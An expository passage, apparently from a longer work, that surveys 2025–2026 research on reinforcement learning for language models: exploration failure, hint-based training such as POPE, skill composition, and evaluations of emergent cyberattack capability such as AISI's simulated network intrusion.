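In the Manufactoria experiment, a program could pass some tests and fail others, so the model could receive partial credit, which led it to its first successes. A competition mathematics problem usually has only a final answer to check, so a solution with one mistake that makes the answer wrong gets the same reward as nonsense. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) looked for a way for a model to learn from such problems when every sampled attempt fails.

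One experiment tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts. Each attempt could run to about 32,000 tokens, so the model rarely failed just because it reached the token limit. Ordinary GRPO, with eight attempts per problem, earned some reward on only about 6% of these problems.

A model that fails 128 times can still have a success rate above zero. In a later test on the same problems, 0.57% of the untrained model's attempts succeeded.

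### Why more random wording did not help

An entropy bonus, a standard remedy for poor exploration, rewards the model for spreading probability over more possible next tokens. When Qu and colleagues added one, the model's choice of tokens became far more random early in training and stayed that way. The model solved about as many hard problems as it did without the bonus.

They also loosened the limit on how much one update can raise the probability of a rare token, so that a lucky success would count for more. This too increased randomness, but the model didn't solve more problems. They suggest that one update is too small to teach the model a whole successful solution, and that it instead mostly raises the probability of words such as "Wait" and "maybe", which almost any text can follow.

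A third approach trains directly on pass@k, rewarding the model when at least one attempt in a group succeeds. Scores on the hard problems fell as k increased. The method still has nothing to reward when every attempt fails, and when one succeeds, it also gives the failed attempts some reward, which weakens the signal from the success.

### Easy problems that get in the way

Qu and colleagues then mixed the hard set with 256 problems that the untrained model solved about 30% of the time, to see whether skills from the easier problems would carry over. The score on the hard set rose faster at first but levelled off below the score from training on the hard problems alone. Problems with a 60% success rate made the result even worse.

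They attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems where it already earns reward, at the expense of those where it doesn't. With eight attempts, a problem with a 30% success rate produces both successes and failures 94% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a problem with a 0.57% success rate. The easy problems therefore supply about twenty times as many groups of attempts with mixed results, which are the ones useful for learning. Because all the problems share the same weights, updates that help with the easy ones can move the model further from solving the hard ones.

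Qu and colleagues separated the effects of relatedness and difficulty in an experiment with one hard and one easy problem. When trained on the hard problem alone, the model received no reward until a lucky success, then learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem made it learn the hard one much more slowly. A related easy problem with a similar success rate did far less harm. Qu and colleagues say in one place that it helped slightly and in another that it delayed learning.

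### Starting from part of a solution

Their remedy, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), shows the model the beginning of a correct human-written solution. For each hard problem, they tried prefixes of several lengths and chose the shortest one from which the untrained model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model trained on equal numbers of problems with and without these hints and received the usual reward for a correct final answer.

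In one problem, the goal is to find the smallest number that a certain sum of n fractions can never exceed. Each fraction compares one number in a circle with the k numbers after it. The hint is to make each number a tiny fraction of the one before. All but k of the fractions then approach 1 and the rest approach 0, so the sum approaches n − k. Finding that arrangement is hard, but working out the sum afterwards is fairly easy.

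This is the same idea as the backward curriculum in Montezuma's Revenge, except that the starting point never moves back. The model also trains only on what it writes after the hint, not on the hint itself.

The table gives results on the hard problems, which were also the training problems, and on HMMT 2025, a competition whose problems were not in the training set.

| Training problems | Hard set, one attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
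|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with hints | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

Training on the hard problems without hints did much better here than the 6% figure suggests. Qu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the final test allowed twice as many tokens per attempt as training did, and 16 attempts instead of eight. The gain from hints is therefore moderate when the training set contains only hard problems, and much larger when it also contains many easy ones, as most training sets do.

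When training included 1,000 easy problems and no hints, the single-attempt score on the hard set fell to 2.2%. The model could still solve a quarter of the set in 16 attempts, so it had found many of the solutions but couldn't produce them reliably. The low score may be partly due to less practice on the hard problems, which made up only a fifth of the training set. But the run with hints included the same easy problems and kept most of its gain.

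Training the model to imitate the full human solutions did not work. The model scored 2.0% on the hard set, and its score on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Qu and colleagues think human solutions are so unlike the model's own reasoning that copying them disrupts that reasoning.

### How practice with a hint carries over

Practising the end of a solution can also affect how a language model begins one, because the model uses the same weights throughout. In the cliff experiment described earlier, the learner was a table with a separate entry for each position, so practice near the end changed nothing at the start. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models only on problems that came with a prefix, and their scores on the same problems without one rose substantially.

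Qu and colleagues explain in two parts why training with hints helps a model solve problems without them. First, the model learns to finish a solution from a promising point, so without a hint it only has to get near that point. Second, reasoning models tend to restate and recheck earlier steps. When the model does this with a hint, it practises from points closer to the original problem, which it might reach by itself.

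To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or rephrasing any of the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them, as the explanation predicts. When solving the problem about fractions unaided, the model trained with the normal instruction looked for extreme arrangements of the numbers, though it did not use the one in the hint. The model trained with the modified instruction did not explore extreme arrangements at all. This is only one example, but it suggests that with the normal instruction the model learned the general approach instead of memorizing the hint.

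### The missing hint at test time

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, measured how much prefixes of a reference solution help a model before any training. On hard competition problems from the MATH dataset, the average reward rose from 0.091 without a prefix to 0.790 with the longest one. That prefix was the entire solution, and they prompted the model to rephrase it, so 0.790 mostly measures copying. The problems they used for training were harder, and the untrained model succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts on them.

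A model trained with hints but tested without them may learn the wrong strategy. Suppose it can either read the answer off the hint, which always works, or solve the problem with a method that works 30% of the time. Training favours reading off the answer, which is useless without the hint.

Agrawal and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the update for each token by

weight = (probability of the token without the hint) / (probability of the token with the hint)

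If the hint made a token ten times as likely, the token gets a tenth of the credit. A step the model would have written without the hint keeps nearly all of its credit.

Applying the correction exactly, to whole responses, provably gives the same average update as training without hints, which is close to zero on problems where the model almost never succeeds. The method avoids this in practice by weighting each token separately, which is no longer exact but preserves more of the signal.

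They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 595 problems it had failed in all 64 attempts, then tested it on three other sets of problems. The average test score was 27.8% with ordinary GRPO, 30.3% with their version of POPE and 31.7% with the correction. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the correction also gave the best test score, but the model solved only 1.3% of its training problems, compared with 6.1% for POPE. One would expect this if the correction removes much of the credit for hinted successes.

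Smaller models scored lower after training with some hint methods than with ordinary GRPO. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 16.4% with the method of Setlur and colleagues and 17.6% with GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that transfer from hinted to unaided problems depends on the model's capacity. However, they ran each method only once at the smaller sizes, so differences this small could be due to chance.

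### Finding the step that mattered

Hints mainly address exploration failure. When some attempts already succeed, the trainer still has to work out which steps made the difference.

One way to find out which steps affected the reward is to go back to the middle of an attempt and try several continuations. They all have the same beginning, so any difference in reward must come from what follows. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ask the model to identify the first wrong step in one of its failed attempts. They restart four times from just before that step, make four fresh attempts from the beginning, and update the model only on the newly written text.

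On programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached the same pass rates two to three times as fast as with GRPO. Restarting at random steps did not give this speedup, so the benefit came from choosing where to restart. This is consistent with the paper's theory, which shows that if only a tenth of the steps leave room for improvement, a method that could identify them perfectly would need about a hundredth as many samples as one that restarts at random.

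By Claude Opus 4.5's judgment, about half of the model's restarts came too late, after the first mistake. At least one of four continuations was correct 28.7% of the time when the restart came early enough, and 16.3% when it came too late. The method needs no reference solutions, but it needs a way to check the results and extra computing to find and diagnose a failed attempt. In the programming experiment, the reward was the share of tests passed, so it already gave partial credit.

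*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has the model find and correct its first mistake. The model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution and writes one replacement step. The researchers discard any replacement that gives away the final answer. They tested this on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 128 attempts.

| Where the new attempt starts | Attempts that succeed |
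|---|---|
| From the beginning | 0.098% |
| Just before the first mistake | 0.073% |
| Just after the first mistake | 0.071% |
| After a correction written without a reference solution | 0.17% |
| After a correction written with a reference solution | 1.56% |

Restarting before the mistake did not help here, presumably because restarts only compare the model's own next steps, and on these problems it rarely had a good one. The correction supplied the missing step, much like a hint in the middle of the solution, and most of its benefit depended on the reference solution. After supervised training on the corrections followed by reinforcement learning, accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose by nearly 14% over the original model.

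The most direct approach is to reward every correct step. In the ten-step task, a learner that gets each step right half the time would earn a reward for the first step in about half its attempts, instead of waiting about a thousand attempts for a complete success. As the early steps improve, the later ones begin to earn rewards too. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) prove in a simplified model that, with step rewards, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than exponentially. They prove the same for a curriculum of gradually longer problems, which needs no feedback on individual steps. Their experiments used that curriculum, so their result for step rewards is theoretical.

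Step rewards take a lot of labor or computation because something has to judge each step. People can label steps, or a trainer can estimate a step's value by sampling continuations from it. With eight continuations for each of 100 steps, grading one attempt takes 800 extra samples. Yang and colleagues add that even an accurate grader only identifies a bad step, and the model still has to find a better one.

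### When easy examples help and when they interfere

Interference seems to contradict the theorem of Ran-Milo and colleagues, in which short problems make long ones learnable. The main difference is whether the easy problems share steps with the hard ones. In the chain-tracing task, short and long problems repeat the same step. Qu and colleagues chose easy problems by success rate, so an easy algebra problem may have no steps in common with a hard geometry problem. Their experiment with one hard and one easy problem supports this explanation, because an unrelated easy problem did more harm than a related one of similar difficulty.

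The gap in difficulty between the easy and hard problems may also matter. The easy problems had success rates of about 30% or 60%, the hard ones had less than 1%, and none fell in between. The theory of Huang and colleagues, described earlier, predicts long plateaus when the gap is this wide. A hint fills the gap with an easier version of the hard problem, which is certain to share the original's remaining steps.

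Similar problems can still interfere with each other. Motwani and colleagues linked school word problems into chains in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 35.1% of two-problem chains. Training on a random mixture of one to five problems lowered this to 12.7%, while training on the same lengths in increasing order raised it to 58.5%. Yet Ran-Milo and colleagues got excellent results when they trained a model of the same size on a mixture of easy and hard equations.

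Slow learning alone can't explain a score well below the untrained model's, so the random mixture must have damaged an ability the model already had. Motwani and colleagues don't identify the cause. The theorem doesn't cover how a large model will respond to a mixture this varied.

### Whether the hint did the hard part

If a model can solve a problem without help after training, its network had the capacity to solve it. But the hard-set scores come from problems the model trained on, and it could have memorized a short answer after finding it with a hint. The improvement on HMMT, from 31.0% to 37.8%, is better evidence that the model learned something general from training with hints.

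Within a single attempt, the hint often supplies the hard part of the solution. Setlur and colleagues gave a model longer and longer prefixes of correct solutions to five problems. Its success rate stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, then jumped. In the problem about fractions, the hint supplies an arrangement that leads almost directly to the correct answer, n − k. The model receives the outcome reward for this answer even if it never proves that no other arrangement gives a larger sum. A success with a hint is therefore weak evidence that the model could have found the idea on its own.

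Other experiments by Setlur and colleagues show that hints can work without giving the model anything it couldn't produce. They sampled a Llama model with 8 billion parameters until it solved each hard problem once, then used the beginnings of those solutions as hints. The model was capable of producing the key ideas, but it found them too rarely during exploration for ordinary training to work. When tested on the training problems without hints, the model trained with hints was more than three times as accurate as one that first imitated the same solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning.

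A prefix can help without containing a good idea. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, trained 7-billion-parameter models partly on prefixes written by models with 1 or 2 billion parameters. Some of these prefixes were misleading, but the trained models usually did better than with ordinary GRPO, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. The unfamiliar openings led the larger models to try approaches they would otherwise have ignored. These were ordinary training problems, so it's unclear whether weak prefixes would help on problems where every attempt fails.

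Even with hints, the model trained by Qu and colleagues failed to solve more than half of the hard set in 16 attempts. They suggest that some problems require knowledge the model doesn't have. For those, the beginning of a solution may not be enough, and the model might have to learn the missing mathematics from the full solution.

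## Combining skills that were learned separately

A hint works only if someone already has a solution to take it from. A model might also learn each part of a hard task on problems it often gets right, then combine the parts in a task it never trained on. If an ability appears without anyone training it, this is the most likely way, so it matters how often models combine skills like this.

By the product rule, a model that rarely fails at any of a few parts should usually succeed at the whole task, provided that combining the parts adds no difficulty. In most of the experiments below, combining them is a separate skill.

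### Nested functions with meaningless names

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that change a string of text, for example by reordering or filtering its characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first solved problems with the definitions in view. The researchers then trained it on its own correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function did.

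In a second stage, one copy of the model trained with GRPO on single functions and another on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). Both received a reward of 1 for the right final string. A third copy trained on pairs by imitating its own correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in this second stage, so no copy could have memorized the combinations.

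| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27–30% |

The copy trained on single functions got about 90% of them right. If nesting added no errors of its own, that copy would have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples, so forgetting the functions can't explain its scores on them. Before training on pairs, the model often ignored part of the nesting or misread which function came first. Afterwards those mistakes were much rarer, and 55% of the remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

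Training on pairs also raised the score on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%. But scores still fell faster with deeper nesting than the product rule predicts. By that rule, a score of 64% on pairs implies about 80% per function, and therefore 51% on triples. The model scored only 27–30% on triples.

The most important result for untrained abilities was that practice at combining skills carried over from one task to another, though only for a model that already had the basic skills of the second task. The second task was Countdown, in which the player gets a few numbers and must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Yuan and colleagues taught the model the basic Countdown skills but no combinations of them, then trained it on pairs of string functions. It then solved 35% of Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty.

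These results also bear on the dispute about whether reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do. Pass@k gains were large on problems the model almost never solved before training and small on those it already solved. Yuan and colleagues argue that averaging over easy and hard problems can hide a new skill.

### Balanced puzzles before lopsided ones

Countdown also shows which combinations are hard to learn. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers, again with GRPO. After training, the smallest model solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles when given 32 attempts at each.

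The table groups the answers by shape. It covers three shapes, each a way of making 24 that ends in a division, and gives the share of answers of each shape that were correct.

| Shape | Example | 1.5-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | (50 − 2) ÷ (5 − 3) | 88% | 91% |
| Three on the left, one on the right | (7 × 7 − 1) ÷ 2 | 77% | 83% |
| One on the left, three on the right | 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) | 61% | 80% |

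The models learned the balanced shape first. It splits into two small, independent problems, whereas the lopsided shapes have an extra level of nesting. The shape with three numbers on the right is the hardest because the model has to write "8 ÷" before it writes the bracket whose value (here, 1/3) makes that division useful. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. The bottleneck is weaker in the larger model. When the final operation was subtraction instead of division, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with three numbers on the right than with three on the left.

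Park and colleagues sampled all the patterns about equally, so the order of learning doesn't come from how common each shape was in training. The usual way of generating puzzles would have favored some patterns, since it can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways and A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. When they used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, the model learned the shapes in a different order, which suggests that the order depends on the training method as well as on the puzzles.

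In another run, they removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from training, along with every four-number pattern built from it. Before training, the model could write expressions in these patterns, but they almost never solved the puzzle it was given, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. After training on the other patterns, it used the missing ones correctly, first with three numbers and then with four. So the model learned combinations it hadn't been trained on, though it had practised many similar ones, as Yuan and colleagues' model had.

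### Joining two ordinary mathematics problems

A trainer can create this kind of practice from existing problems. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. When Qwen3-4B trained on 12,000 mathematics problems, it soon solved about 75% of them on every attempt, leaving only about 3,000 to learn from.

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind the star-graph experiments) reuse the easy problems by chaining them. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3. The answer is 7, which they call X. They then replace the number 1 in the second problem with Y and add that Y is 6 less than X. The model now has to solve the first problem before it can solve the second, and the checker grades only the second answer.

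Training on these pairs raised the 4-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score to 30.5%, compared with 23.3% for training on the original problems. Training on single problems, then pairs, then triples raised it to 37.9%. On three-part problems, training on pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 40% to 69%.

That last jump, from 40% to 69%, looks like Yuan and colleagues' result, but it's weaker evidence that the model learned to combine skills. If the three parts are equally hard and independent, the jump only requires accuracy on each part to rise from 74% to 88%, so a model that had simply become better at single problems could have made it. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar effect. One model that Xu and colleagues tested improved by 2.3 points on single problems and 6.6 points on pairs without ever training on pairs.

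### Where the parts did not add up

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the best-known negative result in *OMEGA*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two mathematical skills separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. The model often improved a lot on the separate skills. On problems about rotating polygons, for example, its score rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. On the combined problems, it gained about 6 points in some cases and nothing in others.

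One of their examples shows why. The two training skills are finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4

The first polynomial factors into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second into (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so their greatest common divisor is x² + 1. This divisor has no real roots, so a model that lists the real roots of both polynomials will never find it. The model has to factor the polynomials and apply the idea of a common divisor to them, and neither training task taught it to do that.

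Sun and colleagues deliberately chose test problems that a model can't solve by applying one skill and then the other, so OMEGA requires more than nested functions do. Their two best pairs of skills produced gains of 7.5 and 15 points, but these shrank or vanished when they swapped in neighboring skills. They conclude that the skills have to be closely related. Programs seem to be easier to combine, as the bouncing-ball experiments suggested.

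In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on a much simpler task with two operations. One replaces every character in a string according to a fixed table, so TSKE3 becomes 4EUOT. The other moves the first character to the end. During pretraining, the model saw each operation applied twice in a row but never one followed by the other. It scored 0% on the mixed sequence, and reinforcement learning on that sequence did not help. When mixed sequences made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, the model scored 75%.

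The 0% is striking for such an easy combination, but the pretraining data may have caused it. Every example fitted the rule "do the same thing again", and a model that had learned this rule would fail every mixed problem even if it could perform both operations perfectly.

Ni and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO can't find solutions the original model lacks. Let Q be the original model's chance of a correct answer, and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. The best a trained model can do while balancing reward against the penalty is

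new chance = aQ / (1 − Q + aQ), where a = e^(1/β)

If Q is zero, the new chance is zero. But a language model's chance is practically never zero, and when it is small, the new chance depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, a is about 22,000, so a chance of one in a million becomes about 2%. With β = 0.001, a has more than 400 digits, and the formula allows near-certain success from almost any starting point. The proof therefore barely limits what training with a weak penalty can achieve. In practice, the limit is still exploration failure.

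### Drills on single steps

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether practice on the parts is good preparation by comparing it directly with practice on the whole. One of the tasks is editing a list. Starting from [1, 2, 3], the model might have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. Positions count from zero, so the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3].

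One copy of Qwen3-4B trained on single edits to a list and another on sequences of edits. Both received the same number of updates and were rewarded only for a correct final list. On this task and four similar ones, training on single edits improved single edits but did little or nothing for sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved both. The two copies ended up about equally good at single edits, so the extra practice that a sequence gives doesn't explain the gap.

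The gap between doing the steps and combining them was widest for building a segment tree, which involves repeatedly splitting a list in half and then merging summaries of the halves. The model could do each step almost perfectly before training. Even after it was drilled on those steps, its accuracy on whole trees fell to nearly zero as the lists grew. The drills can hardly have changed the model, since it already got them right, so the comparison was close to one between a trained model and an untrained one. The result still shows that a model can do every step almost perfectly and fail at the whole task.

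He and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain this:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single steps in the drills, and C measures how poorly the drills cover the situations that come up during a full task. C is at least the number of steps, provided the model has some chance of reaching each step without a mistake. With an error rate of 1%, twenty steps and perfect coverage, the bound is 20%. If one of those situations is ten times rarer in the drills than in the full task, C rises to at least 200 and the bound to at least 200%, which guarantees nothing. In the segment tree, the model sometimes has several possible next steps, which never happens in a single-step drill, so even perfect drill scores can't predict what it will do there.

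Going from sequences to single steps is easier because the first step of a sequence is itself a single-step problem. A model that reliably completes sequences must get that step right.

He and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small trial with software tools. Training on requests that needed one function call did not carry over well to requests that needed several, while training on the longer requests worked for both. This matters to anyone who hopes that a model trained only on single calls will be unable to combine them, or fears that it will be able to. The trial suggests that training on single calls alone does little to teach a model to combine them, but few developers will limit training to single calls.

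Practice on combinations also helped little when the target needed a new operation. Models trained to build ordinary search trees improved only slightly on a two-dimensional version, in which they also had to split points along a chosen dimension. Training directly on that version gave much larger gains. In OMEGA, scores mostly stayed near zero on problems where the trained method no longer worked. On one set of matrix problems, training lowered the score from about 70% to about 40%, apparently because it had entrenched the wrong method.

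### What separates success from failure

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that it can't do so from scratch, and describes the two results as in tension. The second paper's model learned to solve single algebra problems by supervised training, then practised chains of three to five problems with reinforcement learning. It improved substantially if the supervised examples had included two-part chains, but otherwise did not improve at all, even though it had all the separate skills.

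Differences in starting success rates probably explain much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5% of three-function problems before the second stage, and they trained it on pairs, which are easier, so it would have earned some reward from the beginning. A model that has never seen a chain and starts training on chains of three to five parts may earn no reward, which would again be an exploration failure.

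*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* fits this account. Its transformer had seen only chains of elementary symbol replacements in pretraining, yet a final-answer reward taught it to solve problems that it had rarely solved before this training, even with far more attempts. Outcome reward could reinforce those rare successes, whereas Ni and colleagues' model scored zero at the start and did not improve.

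A model also has to learn the separate skills before it learns to combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 10.5% on a zero-shot test after supervised training on combined problems. It scored 36.9% after supervised training on the separate skills followed by reinforcement learning on combinations.

Combining separately learned skills works when the model already has those skills and has practised combining skills, and when that practice was easy enough to earn some reward. The practice can come from other combinations, as with the missing Countdown patterns, and sometimes from another task. Combining skills mostly fails when the full task needs an operation that none of them supplies.

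This makes the failures less reassuring than they look. The researchers who got zero had deliberately kept combinations out of the training data. Nobody does that for a commercial model, whose training includes many worked examples of people combining skills, followed by long tasks of many kinds. Such a model is more like the copy that Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs. The next section is about whether this is enough for something as complicated as a cyberattack.

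### A training method and a theorem

All these models are small by current standards, and most of the tasks are toy problems. Two results from late 2026 show what much stronger models can do with open-ended problems, and they seem to support opposite conclusions.

In October, the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Self-distillation and policy optimization are both older ideas, so the models presumably knew both. Although the models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

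Two newer models that had already learned about the method did better but still did not fully solve the task. Part of the difficulty was therefore finding the method, and part was making it work. We can't tell from this comparison how large each part was, because the newer models may have differed in other ways too.

On December 2, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The question is whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a well-behaved transformation) on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space, other than the single point zero, into itself. As the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), the answer is no, and the five-page proof constructs a counterexample.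 An internal model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

No one had this solution, so no one could have shown it to the model. That rules out the strongest version of the claim that language models can only repeat solutions from their training data. The Epoch test is a reason not to assume that a model with all the parts will find a good combination whenever someone asks for one. The two results are compatible because a proof needs only one success, out of any number of attempts on any number of problems, and companies announce the successes, while Epoch chose its target in advance and reported how far the models got.

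But neither result isolates learning from outcome reward, because the models searched for an answer using weights that earlier training had set. That training mixed human text, worked examples and several kinds of reward, and nobody outside the companies can say which of these ingredients supplied the crucial step. The models also had much richer feedback during the search than a 1 or a 0 at the end. A training experiment returns a score that shows whether a change helped, and a mathematician or a model can check a proof one lemma at a time.

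A test of what outcome reward contributed would give the same problem to copies of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools and number of attempts. If only the later copy succeeded, that would show that the training mattered. A further comparison, with a copy trained only on the separate skills, would be needed to show whether the model had learned to combine them.

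## Simulated cyberattacks and abilities no one trained directly

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at breaking into software that the company at first offered it only to selected companies and open-source developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

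If they are right, Mythos Preview combined skills from its training to do a task it had not trained on, as small models did with nested functions, but on a much larger scale. A cyberattack is a demanding test of this because it takes many different steps, and an attacker who gets stuck on one may never reach the target. AI companies don't publish their training data, so this case can't settle the question as cleanly as a small experiment could. But the test scores show that an ability can go from nearly absent to strong between one model and the next.

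### Two exploits, then 181

An exploit is a program that uses a bug to take control of the software containing it. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found bugs in the Firefox browser, which Firefox's developers then fixed. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for these bugs, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits in the same test and gained partial control 29 more times.

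Opus 4.6's success rate was therefore above zero, but only around 1% or less. Similarly, after its warm-up with partial credit, the Manufactoria model wrote correct programs so rarely that a short test would have missed them.

In a second test, Carlini and colleagues measured how serious a crash each model could cause in about a thousand open-source projects, on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Each model ran once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points. Opus 4.6 and another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached level 1 between 150 and 175 times, level 2 about 100 times and level 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a little more than twice as many as either of the other models. It also caused a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, which the other models never reached.

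### What "not explicitly" leaves open

In its statement, Anthropic describes the purpose of the training but says little about the data. A model can learn a lot about attacks from training meant for other purposes. Public text includes security textbooks, reports on old attacks and the code changes that fixed old bugs. A coding exercise that rewards a model for finding and repairing a fault also gives it practice for attacks, since an attacker must find a fault before exploiting it. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that help the model patch bugs also help it exploit them.

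The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further than Anthropic's own sentence and reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's sentence would still be true if the training had included, say, defensive security work. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, raises the opposite suspicion, that explicit reinforcement learning probably drove the gains in cyber ability more than any research breakthrough or larger pretraining run did.

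There is better evidence that Mythos Preview was not simply recalling old solutions. Carlini and colleagues had it look for unreported bugs, and it found thousands that it rated as serious, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Human experts reviewed 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The model can't have memorized reports of bugs that no one knew about, but its training could have included plenty of practice at finding similar ones.

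### Thirty-two steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated attack called The Last Ones. Its 32 steps go from exploring a small company's network to taking complete control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

AISI also sets short exercises that each test one skill. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The simulated attack tests whether a model can combine such skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 runs and completing 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, never finished and averaged 16 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast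 is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that failing one ends the run. By the product rule, finishing 3 runs in 10 then implies an accuracy per step of

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%

and finishing 6 in 10 implies about 98.4%. On this model, an improvement of about two percentage points on each step doubles the number of finished attacks.

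Ten runs are too few to estimate these figures precisely. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for the true success rate, or 92% to 98.7% per step. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could also be luck. If they were equally good and nine of their twenty runs succeeded, the later version would have at least six of those successes about 18% of the time. But the later version probably was better, because it also finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the first version could not complete.

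### Where the runs got stuck

The equal-steps model also predicts how far an average run should get. If q is the accuracy per step, the chance of completing at least k steps is qᵏ, so

average steps = q + q² + … + q³² = q(1 − q³²) / (1 − q)

With q = 96.3%, this gives 18.3 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22.

The mismatch is easier to interpret if we look only at the runs that failed. Mythos Preview's ten runs averaged 22 steps, for a total of 220. The three finished runs account for 96, which leaves 124 for the seven that failed, or about 17.7 each. Under the equal-steps model, a run is more likely to end at an early step than at a later one, because it has to get through the early steps to reach the later one. Failed runs should therefore average less than 15.5 steps, the midpoint between 0 and 31, whatever the value of q. Mythos Preview's failed runs averaged 17.7, and Opus 4.6, which failed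 every run, averaged 16.

With so few runs, chance could explain either excess, but both are in the direction we would expect if the attack has a few hard steps and many easy ones. If Mythos Preview always completed the first 18 steps, got past the nineteenth 30% of the time, and then always completed the rest, it would finish 3 runs in 10 and average 22.2 steps, which fits both numbers. Going from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 would then require a large improvement on the nineteenth step and none on the others.

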